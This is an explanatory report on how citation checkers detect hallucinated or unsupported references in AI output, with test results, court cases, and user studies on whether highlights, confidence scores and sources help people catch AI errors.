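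## Can a citation checker tell a sound reference from a bad one?

A reference can pass an existence check because the cited work is real, and still fail a support check because the work doesn't say what the answer cites it for. Suppose the chatbot in the bridge example had cited a real source for its wrong date, such as the 1941 report on the collapse that Ammann, von Kármán and Woodruff wrote for the US government. The report would pass an existence check, because libraries hold copies of it. It should fail a support check, because the bridge opened in 1940 and the report gives no reason to think it opened in 1938.

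Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, describes a database that sorts AI errors in court filings into several types, including invented cases, false quotations from real cases and misrepresentations of real cases. Checking that a cited case exists can catch only the invented cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the false quotation marks from a brief but left in the false statements of law.

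### How an existence check works

One paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, credits "Webvoyager: Building an end-to-end web agent with large multimodal models" to John Doe and Jane Smith. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, report that a paper with this title exists, but that the authors are made up and the preprint number leads to a different paper. An existence checker would process the reference in five steps:

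1. It finds the reference list and separates the entries. In a PDF, it also has to rejoin entries that run over a line or a page.
2. It splits the entry into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference) and year.
3. It searches one or more catalogues for similar records.
4. It scores how closely the best record matches the reference.
5. It compares the score with a cutoff and gives a verdict.

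Tools differ most in the scoring, and three of them would treat Doe and Smith in three different ways.

*HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool of the same name, designed to run offline on a laptop. The tool compares only titles. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other, divides by the length of the longer title, and subtracts the result from 1. A score of at least 0.9 counts as a match. The Webvoyager reference passes because its title exactly matches a real one.

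The reference checker on AtomGPT, a website of AI tools for scientists, searches Semantic Scholar, a catalogue of more than 200 million papers. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, give its formula:

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

Each similarity runs from 0 to 100. A reference with a total of 80 or more is labelled "verified", 60 to 79 "partial", and anything lower "likely hallucinated". The Doe and Smith reference would get 60 points for the title, none for the authors and at most 15 for the venue, so it would be labelled "partial". Any reference with a perfect title match gets at least 60 points, so the tool cannot label it "likely hallucinated" even if every author is invented.

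Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a tool that penalises false authors more heavily. It first searches CrossRef, which holds records of over 140 million works. If the match is weak or shows a discrepancy, it then searches two other catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. When the title matches but the authors don't, it subtracts half the shortfall in the author score, which here gives 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50. It then deducts more points for each name that looks invented. A reference must score above 50 to count as existing, so the tool should reject this one.

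The best verdict depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who wants to read the Webvoyager paper can find it from the title, so passing the reference does little harm. An editor who wants to know whether a manuscript's writers looked at their sources should see a warning.

### False flags and missed errors

Gaps in the catalogues cause many false flags. Abbonato notes that CrossRef may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. HalluCiteChecker's default databases cover mainly computing, linguistics and preprints, so it would probably flag the 1941 bridge report. It would also flag a paper published after its latest database update. AtomGPT's checker depends on Semantic Scholar, a live service that limits how many requests it answers. When Semantic Scholar returns nothing, the checker gives a score of zero, so it could label a real paper "likely hallucinated" because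 the service was busy.

Searching more catalogues helps when one has gaps, but it can also create false flags. In CheckIfExist's published algorithm, the second round of searches confirms an author only if all three catalogues list that author for the work, and it marks any other author as a possible fabrication. Read literally, the algorithm flags every author if even one catalogue lacks the paper.

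Garbled text can also make a simple checker report a real reference as "not found". *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) separates three situations that such a checker would report this way: a dead identifier link, a partial match that probably reflects a parsing error, and no recognisable match. Only the last suggests that someone invented the work.

A fixed similarity cutoff allows more errors in long titles than in short ones. At HalluCiteChecker's cutoff of 0.9, a 20-character title can differ by two characters, so the tool wrongly flags a real paper if the citation has three typos in a title of that length. The Webvoyager title has 73 characters and can differ by seven. Changing "large" to "small" in that title takes five edits and leaves a similarity score of 0.93, so an invented paper about small multimodal models would pass.

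References that combine parts of real papers are also hard to catch. Shmatko and colleagues found one that credits DeepFM, a method for predicting clicks on advertisements, to Kingma and Ba. The reference takes its title from one real paper and its authors, date and venue from another.

Missing information can also help an invented reference pass. AtomGPT's checker labelled six of the 100 false references in its developers' test "verified". In one of these, the title matched perfectly, a third of the authors matched, and the tool failed to extract a venue. The tool replaces a missing field's score with the title score, so the reference got 60 points for the title, 8.3 for the authors and 15 for the venue, a total of 83.3. If the missing venue had counted as zero, the total would have been 68.3 and the label "partial". For two other references the tool extracted no authors, so the title score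 had at least 85% of the weight in the final score.

### How the tools did in tests

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares five tools developed by other people. Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from three scholarly documents by hand and judged 33 to be problematic. Not all 33 were invented, since the problems included wrong titles, authors or venues, bad identifiers, and works that Badalova and Mayr could not verify.

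| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags didn't help users identify the problem references. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one conference series, which may explain the result. HalluCiteChecker missed 15 problem references, probably in part because it compares only titles and the test set included errors in authors, venues and identifiers.

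This is a small test, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. Nearly a third of the references were bad. In a list with fewer bad references, a smaller share of the flags would be correct, for the base-rate reasons explained in the previous section. Badalova and Mayr attribute many of the errors to faulty extraction from PDFs. A browser extension that reads a chatbot's reply as plain text would avoid that problem, but gaps in the catalogues and incomplete records would still affect it.

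Developers' tests of their own tools often don't show how often the tools wrongly flag valid references. Sakai and colleagues confirmed that HalluCiteChecker finds invented references they had already identified in conference papers. Otherwise, they mainly measured its speed, and it took about 12 minutes to check 100 papers on a MacBook Pro. Abbonato reports using known hallucinated and valid references to choose CheckIfExist's cutoffs, but gives no error rates.

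AtomGPT's developers tested their checker on the 100 false references that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS papers with its own checker and published. AtomGPT's checker labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and six "verified", so it caught 94% if "partial" counts as a flag and 66% if it doesn't. The test excludes any false references that GPTZero's checker missed. It also contains no sound references, so a tool that flagged everything would get a perfect score, as Neralla and colleagues acknowledge.

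The false references had an average title similarity of 62 out of 100, but an average author similarity of only 8 where the tool could extract authors. A mismatch in authors was therefore the best clue that a reference was false, although the formula gives the title more than twice as much weight.

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test that did include sound references. One set contained 3,586 sound references and 2,500 bad ones that the researchers made by altering the titles, authors or other details of real references. The other contained 2,889 sound references and 467 bad ones from real scholarly documents, which the researchers checked by hand. They compared their own tool with GPTZero's checker and several general-purpose models.

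| Checker | Altered set: bad references caught | Altered set: sound references flagged | Real documents: bad references caught | Real documents: sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own tool | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

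Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references resemble natural errors, because GPTZero caught 72% of the bad references in both sets. That comparison leaves out the sound references. GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of them in the set with altered references and 47% in the set with natural errors, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from zero to 48%. References in real documents are often incomplete or oddly formatted, so a test on tidy ones can greatly overstate a checker's accuracy.

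CiteAudit's tool did best by a wide margin. It searches a store of previously verified references, then the web, then scholarly catalogues, and a model compares the reference with the results. It counts any change to a content word in a paper's title as a mismatch, so it should catch the change from "large" to "small". But a quarter of its flags on real documents were wrong. The team that built the tool also built the test and labelled the references, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues noticed that the general-purpose models didn't reliably search for a reference even when told to. Those models now have successors, but the problem may persist.

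### Checking whether the source supports the claim

In a support check, the tool pairs each claim with its citation, fetches the source, and finds the relevant passage. A model then judges whether the passage supports the claim.

Pairing sentences with their sources is hard because chatbots often put one link after several sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that applies such a link to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. If the source covers only the last sentence, the earlier ones will fail the check, even though the link may have been for the last sentence alone.

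A citation checker can't fetch the full text of a source behind a paywall. If it gets only an abstract or a login page, it should report that it could not check the claim. Marking the claim "unsupported" instead penalises answers that cite subscription journals.

A checker can also miss evidence in a long source, because to save time and money it may read only part of the text or search it for a few promising passages. When Onweller and colleagues' checker judges whether a source is on the right topic, it reads at most 5,000 characters, about two pages. That is usually enough to identify the topic, but a support check with the same limit would miss a date on page 90 of the bridge report.

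A citation is hard to judge when the source supports only part of a sentence. Suppose a chatbot writes that a bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a 40-mile-an-hour wind, and cites a page that gives both dates but not the wind speed. A checker that must answer yes or no will reject the whole sentence. Splitting the sentence into separate claims would let the checker flag only the wind speed.

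A support check also doesn't establish whether a claim is true. If the cited page wrongly gives 1938, a chatbot's claim that repeats 1938 passes. The check also fails a true claim if its link is wrong.

Onweller and colleagues used their checker on research reports that 14 models wrote using web search. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims that cited them. The gap was clearest for GPT-5.4. All its links worked and 94% were on topic, but only 48% of the claims had support. All of these models now have successors.

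More searching made the results worse. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls (searches and similar actions) from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who judged the reports by their links would not have noticed the decline.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the scoring rules. Onweller and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge model uncertain. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, a small sample for 14 models. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other benchmarks. In one, from 2025, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94%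 for Claude with search. In the other, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, in which specialist legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

Even by the most favourable of these figures, about one citation in 17 does not support its claim. A working link is therefore weak evidence for the claim beside it, and a tool that checks only whether sources exist will miss most of these errors.

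### What checkers found in research papers

GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. It published a list of 100 confirmed false references. GPTZero's page gives two figures for the number of affected papers, 51 and 53. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. At least 13 of the listed references come from one paper about measuring uncertainty in language models. A month earlier, GPTZero had reported 50 false references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, another AI conference.

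A member of GPTZero's staff verified each of the 100 references by hand. If Shi and colleagues' results are a fair guide, this step was essential, because the company's checker flagged nearly half of the sound references in their real documents. Some references on the list cite real papers but get the details wrong. One leaves out two authors, adds another and names the wrong conference. Neralla and colleagues cite a manual classification of the list in which 66% of the references were total fabrications and 27% were partly corrupted versions of real ones.

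*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all the papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference, half of them from EMNLP 2025. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 found references to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks.

Counts of hallucinated references depend on how much checking follows the automated search. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, started with 464 candidates. In 225, the title typically matched a real publication but the listed authors did not. For the other 239, the search found no matching title. The researchers called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed to find the work and the reference contained demonstrably false details.

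Two large audits that Badalova and Mayr summarise show how much the measured rate of fabricated references depends on the method. One, published in *The Lancet*, counted individual references that had failed several checks, including some by hand. It found 4,046 fabricated references among about 97 million in an archive of biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, or roughly one in 24,000. The other used the rise in unmatched titles since language models came into use to estimate that 0.27% of references in the same archive in 2025 were hallucinated, or about one in 370. Fabrication became more common during the period, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

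On either estimate, bad references are rare in published papers, so a checker with even a modest false-flag rate will mostly flag sound ones. Checkers are more promising for chatbot answers. Onweller and colleagues cite earlier research that found citation hallucination rates of 11% to 57% across commercial models.

### What happened in court

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 12 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people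 who represent themselves.

These figures come from courts rather than from citation checkers. Charlotin explains that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. Some of the increase may also reflect judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more carefully.

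The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows why a checker needs evidence from outside the answering model. The lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. A support check that used those copies might have found that they supported the brief. Hicks recommends checking against real court records, and the Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, builds free tools for this.

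A more recent case suggests that finding errors isn't always enough. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose law clerk had caught fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal work. The clerk's warning was equivalent to a good annotator's flag, but the lawyer passed it back to the answering model instead of reading the cases.

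### Do readers open the sources?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links help people reject wrong answers. The study asked 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct.

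| Shown with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Sources alone improved people's accuracy both when the AI's answer was right and when it was wrong, so they reduced underreliance and overreliance. Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer in either case. When the answer included an explanation, as most chatbots' answers do by default, adding sources raised accuracy on wrong answers only from 17% to 23%.

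Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the kind of people who check.

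The sources in this experiment were also better than many that chatbots provide: all were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. When a source doesn't support the claim, people who open it could discover the problem, but those who don't may find the answer more convincing. Participants shown a wrong answer without an explanation rated their confidence at 4.9 out of 7 when it had no sources and 5.4 when it did. Several said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. A tick from a tool that checks whether sources exist might have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test one.

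Some errors were visible without opening a link. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One described skin as containing a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. With only three such questions, something else about them may have contributed to the difference. The researchers suggest highlighting contradictions within an answer, which an annotator could look for without a catalogue or access to the source.

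People can be more diligent than these clicking rates suggest. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, and they opened sources at a rate of 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The researchers caution that thinking aloud can itself change how people behave.

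## Do highlights and confidence scores help people catch errors?

Highlights helped a great deal in one experiment and little or not at all in several others. In the first, coloured highlights doubled the share of people who made the right choice after an AI search tool gave them wrong figures. In other experiments, highlights made people more wary of both correct and incorrect advice, or made them agree with the AI more often. The experiments differed in how well the highlights matched the errors, how easily people could check a claim, how hard the questions were and what the researchers measured.

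### Highlights on a car comparison

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people chose between pairs of SUVs for an imaginary delivery business. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every comparison had a correct answer.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI users took about half as long, and on ordinary comparisons both groups were right more than 90% of the time. In the last comparison, which involved the Toyota 4Runner, GPT-3.5 tended to report the car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for the figure with the seats down. On that comparison, 93% of the search-engine users chose correctly, against 47% of the AI users. Of the 51 AI users, 30 asked only one question,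 and 23 of those received a wrong answer and followed it. The two groups still rated their tools equally reliable.

The second experiment tested highlights on 120 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Everyone used an AI search tool to make three comparisons. One group saw plain text, a second saw measurements highlighted in green or red, and a third saw only the red highlights. Red meant that the model had given the number a token probability of 50% or less.

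On the third comparison, where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of the plain-text group chose the correct vehicle, compared with 58% of the group shown red and green highlights and 53% of the group shown red alone. Both gains were statistically significant. Guessing between the two vehicles would be right 50% of the time, so the wrong answer left the plain-text group doing worse than chance, and the highlights brought the other two groups slightly above it.

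People did better with highlights because they asked the tool again. In the plain-text group, 19 people asked for the whole comparison in a single question, and only two of them followed up usefully. In the highlighted groups, people who did the same followed up more often when the answer was wrong (15 of 31, on the third comparison) than when it was right (five of 24, on the second). The highlights did not significantly change how reliable people thought the tool was.

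The researchers arranged for low confidence to coincide with errors. They used GPT-3, which was already out of date, because GPT-3.5 did not provide token probabilities. They gave the model the true measurements in hidden instructions for every question except the first one on the third comparison. The model was therefore mostly right and confident until that question, and anyone who then asked again could get the right figures. With a real chatbot, a confident error would not turn red, and asking again might not correct it. The experiment shows what highlights can do when they mark the errors and asking again corrects them.

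### Less reliance, but not better reliance

Highlights can also make people less likely to follow correct advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested for this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* by giving 400 people in the United States a mix of good and bad advice. Each participant answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two glass jars. They first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the LSAT questions was right. Participants earned a small bonus for correct answers.

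The advice came in four versions. The first was plain, and the second added a reminder to verify the information. The third highlighted words in red if their token probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between 37% and 61%. The fourth left out the final answer, so readers had to work it out from the reasoning.

Bo and colleagues considered only the cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice, because only then did the participant have to choose between them. They sorted these cases into four groups:

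- PL: the person followed the advice, and it improved their answer.
- NS: the person kept their own answer, although the advice would have improved it.
- PS: the person kept their own answer, and the advice would not have improved it.
- NL: the person followed the advice, and it did not improve their answer.

They then calculated three measures:

- Relative LLM reliance (RLR) = PL / (PL + NS), the share of helpful advice that people followed.
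- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = PS / (PS + NL), the share of unhelpful advice that people resisted.
- Appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) = RLR / (1 − RSR), the rate of following helpful advice divided by the rate of following unhelpful advice.

Someone who accepts all advice has an RLR of 1, an RSR of 0 and an ARR of 1. An ARR of 1 means that a person follows good and bad advice equally often, and a higher ratio means that they can tell the two apart to some extent. The LSAT results were as follows:

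| Version of the advice | Helpful advice followed (RLR) | Unhelpful advice resisted (RSR) | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With highlights | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlights reduced overreliance. People followed wrong advice 38% of the time instead of 56%, a statistically significant drop. They also followed right advice less often (52% instead of 66%), but neither that drop nor the rise in the ARR from 1.17 to 1.35 was statistically significant.

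Only the disclaimer raised the ARR significantly. Since it appeared under every answer, it could not have helped anyone identify which answers to doubt. It may simply have prompted people to think again. The evidence that the disclaimer helped is fairly weak, because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, although they made many, and the disclaimer did not significantly raise the ARR on the bean task.

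None of the versions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final LSAT answers. One reason is that rejecting wrong advice helps only if the person's own answer is right, and participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time. Suppose people's first answers differ from right advice in 100 cases and from wrong advice in another 100. Based on the table, highlights would stop people from following wrong advice in 18 cases, but their own answer would be right in only six or seven of those. Highlights would also lead people to reject right advice in 14 cases.

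In the bean task, people could follow the advice partway. Someone who first guessed 300, read advice to say 500 and settled on 400 had moved half the distance. About the same share of people moved at least slightly towards helpful advice with highlights (93%) as with plain advice (91%). But only 30% adopted it almost completely with highlights, compared with 47% with plain advice. The highlights made people more hesitant to adopt good advice in full, but didn't make them significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

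On the LSAT questions, people who saw highlights gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain text did.

Participants could not ask follow-up questions, and the researchers told them not to consult outside sources, so they had to judge the advice by rereading it. The car buyers, by contrast, could query the tool again.

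### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people in the United States, most with degrees and none working in medicine, to each answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with a response from GPT-4o-mini, and four of the eight responses were wrong. Participants could check the responses by opening links in them or using a Google search panel beside them.

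The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. The first saw no scores. The second saw each word shaded in red according to its token probability, with darker red meaning more uncertainty. The third saw a diagram that split the response into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score. The fourth saw a single bar showing a score for the whole response. The scores in the diagram and the bar came from the model's own statements about its confidence.

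| Scores shown for | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Each word | 73% | No significant drop | No significant drop | 65% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| The whole response | 66% | No significant drop | No significant drop | 62% |

Accuracy did not improve in any group, and the small differences between groups were not significant.

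Word-level scores raised agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, or slightly less than half a question out of eight. The researchers found no sign that the increase was larger for correct responses. Half of the responses were wrong, so agreeing more often with right and wrong ones alike could not improve accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people about parts of a response, so a reader who sees a few dark red words may feel safer about the pale ones. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others found it distracting.

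People who saw the diagram agreed with the AI about as often as people who saw no scores, but they checked its responses less. Twelve people in the diagram group did not verify responses, compared with five who saw the bar and four who saw the shaded words. The researchers think that some participants treated the diagram itself as a check. An annotator that displays a detailed analysis could therefore discourage users from doing the search that would have exposed an error. The diagram's scores also came from the model that had written the response, so studying them could not replace checking an independent source.

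The bar for the whole response lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale, and the diagram lowered it to 3.96. The bar did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI.

The three displays differed not only in level of detail but also in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the scores, so the study does not show that word-level scores always raise agreement or that scores for reasoning steps always reduce checking. Villavicencio and colleagues accepted the additional differences because each level of detail calls for a different method in practice.

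The scores may also have been poor indicators of which responses were wrong. The researchers did not pick responses with accurate scores, because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of real models. They balanced the eight questions for high and low uncertainty. If high and low scores were equally common on right and wrong responses, nobody could have used them to tell the two apart.

### Does a more informative score help?

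In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of highlights in an otherwise identical tool. They asked 30 programmers at a large American technology company to correct three short Python programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Each programmer corrected one program without highlights, one with highlights on tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

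To find the likely edits, the researchers first asked nine other programmers to correct the same code. Six people worked on each program, and the tool highlighted any token that at least four of them had changed. The researchers set the token probability cutoff so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters in total.

Highlights based on low token probability and highlights based on likely edits marked very different parts of the code. The low-probability highlights often fell on the start of a function, a comparison sign or a new variable name. The model could have continued in several ways at these points, and the code there was often correct. In one program, these highlights missed obvious errors that the likely-edit highlights marked, such as the use of "end" as a keyword, which Python does not have.

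| Result | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Automated tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added to the code | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights based on likely edits than with highlights based on token probabilities, and they added significantly less code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not significant, but the sample was small (30 people) and the time limit cut many attempts short. 70% of attempts reached the limit with no highlights or with token probabilities, compared with 44% with likely edits.

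The programmers changed 26% of the tokens highlighted for low probability, and 23% of the same tokens when there were no highlights. For tokens highlighted as likely to be edited, the figures were 65% and 47%. So highlights had a substantial effect when they marked something that programmers could see a reason to change, and very little effect otherwise.

One program added an unwanted "0" to its output, and the likely-edits version highlighted only that character. Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw this highlight made no further fix, as did five of the 21 who didn't see it. The three finished sooner on average, which may mean that they trusted the highlight too much, but three people are too few to tell.

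The likely-edits highlights were close to an answer key, because other programmers had already corrected the same code. A company that records how its users edit AI-written code could train a model to predict edits to new code. The maker of a browser extension would find it harder to train such a model for chatbot answers, because people rarely correct them in a form that could be used for training.

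*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) also went beyond what a working tool could provide by using handcrafted responses and scores. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes an experiment with perfect indicators, in which participants saw a score near 1 beside each accurate summary and near 0 beside each hallucinated one. Experiments like these can show whether people understand a display, but not how well they would do with an annotator that makes mistakes.

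A study of translators suggests that accuracy is not all that matters. For *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) hired 42 professionals, 24 of whom corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch over two weeks. Some translators saw no highlights. Others saw highlights based on a model trained to find translation errors, a measure of the translation system's uncertainty, or edits by three other translators, in which case a word was highlighted if at least two of the three had changed it.

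Better highlights made only a modest difference. Even with human-made highlights, translators were not consistently faster than those without any, and the overall quality of their work was similar. The clearest benefit was in correcting 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed meanings and altered numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without them. Only the uncertainty measure flagged all 13 in both languages.

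Translators working into Italian edited more than twice as much text when they had highlights as colleagues who didn't, while those working into Dutch edited about a third less with highlights. Each combination of language and highlighting method had only three translators, so individual habits could explain part of the difference. Sarti and colleagues think culture may also contribute.

Professional translators compare every sentence with the original anyway, so a highlight adds less for them than for someone who would otherwise accept the text. This could explain why near-perfect highlights helped the programmers more than the translators. An informative score seems necessary for a large benefit but isn't sufficient.

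Zhu et al. (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, found a larger benefit from tailored warnings. When AI answers contained many hallucinations, people given tailored warnings answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for people given a standard warning. The figures were 89% and 81% when there were few hallucinations, and 100% and 97% when there were none. This differs from the LSAT result, where a standard disclaimer did at least as well as highlights on particular words. But those highlights reflected how predictable the wording was, which is weak evidence of whether a logical argument holds.

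The confidence scores in the older experiments may not represent what today's models can provide. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 used a wide range of confidence ratings, and its answers were right more often when the ratings were higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly gave ratings of either about 25% or more than 80%. The medical experiment might have turned out differently with ratings as good as Claude Opus 4.6's.

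### How easy and how hard the checks were

Even a good flag is of little use to someone who can't check the answer it marks. The car buyers could ask the tool again and get the true measurements, and the programmers could run automated tests, but participants in the LSAT experiment could only reread the question and the advice.

Participants in the medical experiment could check answers using links and a search engine, but Villavicencio and colleagues had chosen questions that popular search engines could not readily answer. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident but still got half of them wrong, so more checking would have done little to help this person.

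The programmers' results show that good highlights are needed as well as easy checking. The programmers had the same tests whichever highlights they saw, but highlights based on token probability did not help them.

Irons and colleagues found that people who judged AI-extracted facts using relevant passages from the source did about as well as people who had the full document, and worked faster. An annotator could attach such a passage to each flag. For example, if 1938 were flagged as the opening year of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, the reader could immediately compare it with a sentence from a history of the bridge.

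Task difficulty probably matters too, but these experiments can't separate its effect from that of how easy the answers are to check. The LSAT and medical questions were hard for the participants and hard to check. The car comparison was easy once a person had the right measurements. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give people equally difficult questions with different means of checking, or questions of different difficulty with the same means of checking.

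### What the researchers counted as success

The experiments with cars and LSAT questions conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The main result with cars comes from a comparison that the AI usually got wrong, so anything that made people more suspicious would have looked helpful. In the LSAT experiment, highlights cut overreliance on wrong advice by about a third, but the overall result looks less favourable because Bo and colleagues also counted the right advice that people rejected.

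Spatharioti and colleagues included two comparisons on which the AI was usually right, and highlights did no visible harm there. But the model was mostly confident on them, so people saw few flags on correct claims. The experiment therefore couldn't show how people respond when such flags are common.

The balance between benefit and harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half of the LSAT advice was wrong, far more than most people would tolerate from a chatbot. Suppose the advice is right in 95 of 100 disagreements and people behave as they did in the experiment. They would follow about 63 pieces of right advice and three of wrong advice without highlights, and about 49 and two with them. Highlights would lead them to reject 13 or 14 more pieces of right advice to avoid one wrong one. People would probably trust a more accurate system more, so these figures are only an illustration.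 Highlights could still be worthwhile if one bad answer could do serious harm.

The medical experiment fits this explanation less well, because word-level scores increased reliance there instead of reducing it. The highlights in the LSAT experiment also used token probabilities, so the source of the scores can't explain the difference. The two experiments differed in subject, in shading and in whether links were available, and no experiment has tested which of these was responsible.

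People's opinions of highlights are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase according to its score. The study measured trust and how easy people found it to assess accuracy, but these measures don't show that they caught more errors. By contrast, most of the translators said that highlights did not help them find errors they would otherwise have missed, yet the groups with highlights corrected more of the planted errors.

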